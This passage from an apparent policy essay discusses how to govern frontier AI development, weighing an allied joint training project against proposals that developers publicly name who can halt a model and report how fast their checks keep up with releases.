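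Rivals have accepted intrusive checks before. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite the 1987 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to let inspectors onto each other's missile sites. It lasted until 2019, when the United States withdrew and accused Russia of cheating. Limits on AI would be harder to verify than limits on missiles, because a data centre that trains a dangerous model looks much like one that serves customers. Threatening to cut off chips would also work poorly against the United States, because its own companies design most of them.

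### An allied project

Belfield also suggests that the United States and its allies carry out frontier training runs together, in partnership with companies. They would start with a pilot, increase investment if it succeeded, and gradually absorb the remaining projects. He thinks this could be more legitimate, more secure and less open to misuse than projects run by one company or one country. The partnership would end the race between American labs and give people in allied countries some say through their own governments.

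A joint Western project would also put the most capable AI in one place, which is the first step in the sequence by which a democracy might lose its checks. If the United States hosted the data centres, a future president could shut the allies out, and dissatisfied researchers would have no rival developer to join. The allies would be a real check only if they could stop the project themselves, for example because they hosted some of the chips or the model's weights. China might also see the project as more threatening than several competing companies. Belfield leaves agreements with adversaries to the final phase, when they may be hardest to reach.

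### Asking who can say no

Rosenbacke and colleagues want every developer to start with a much smaller step that doesn't require anyone to slow down, which is to answer three questions publicly. Who inside the company can stop a model, and who is accountable for approving it? Who outside the company checks the decision, and what can they do if they disagree? What happens when AI builds AI faster than people can check it?

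A proper answer would include a named person, a date, a number that others can measure, and a power to stop that someone has used or tested. A company that had never stopped anything could say so. The company would also publish how long it takes to build each system and how long to check it. If it built a new system every two months but needed three months to check each one, the public could see its checks falling further behind with each release.

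One laboratory could do this next week without giving up its place in the race, so the trap in the two-country example doesn't apply. Rosenbacke and colleagues looked at fifty older safeguards, from football referees to automatic halts on stock exchanges, and found that almost all began as a single rule that one party adopted alone. This is encouraging but not very strong evidence, because the list leaves out safeguards that never caught on.

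They say publication is only a start. A contract would then give an outsider the power to stop a developer, and a law would later secure that power. Without those steps, a company could name the person who approved a dangerous model and release it anyway. But the answers would be useful whatever one thinks about China. People who want the United States to lead because its institutions can say no to a developer or a president should be able to name who would do it.
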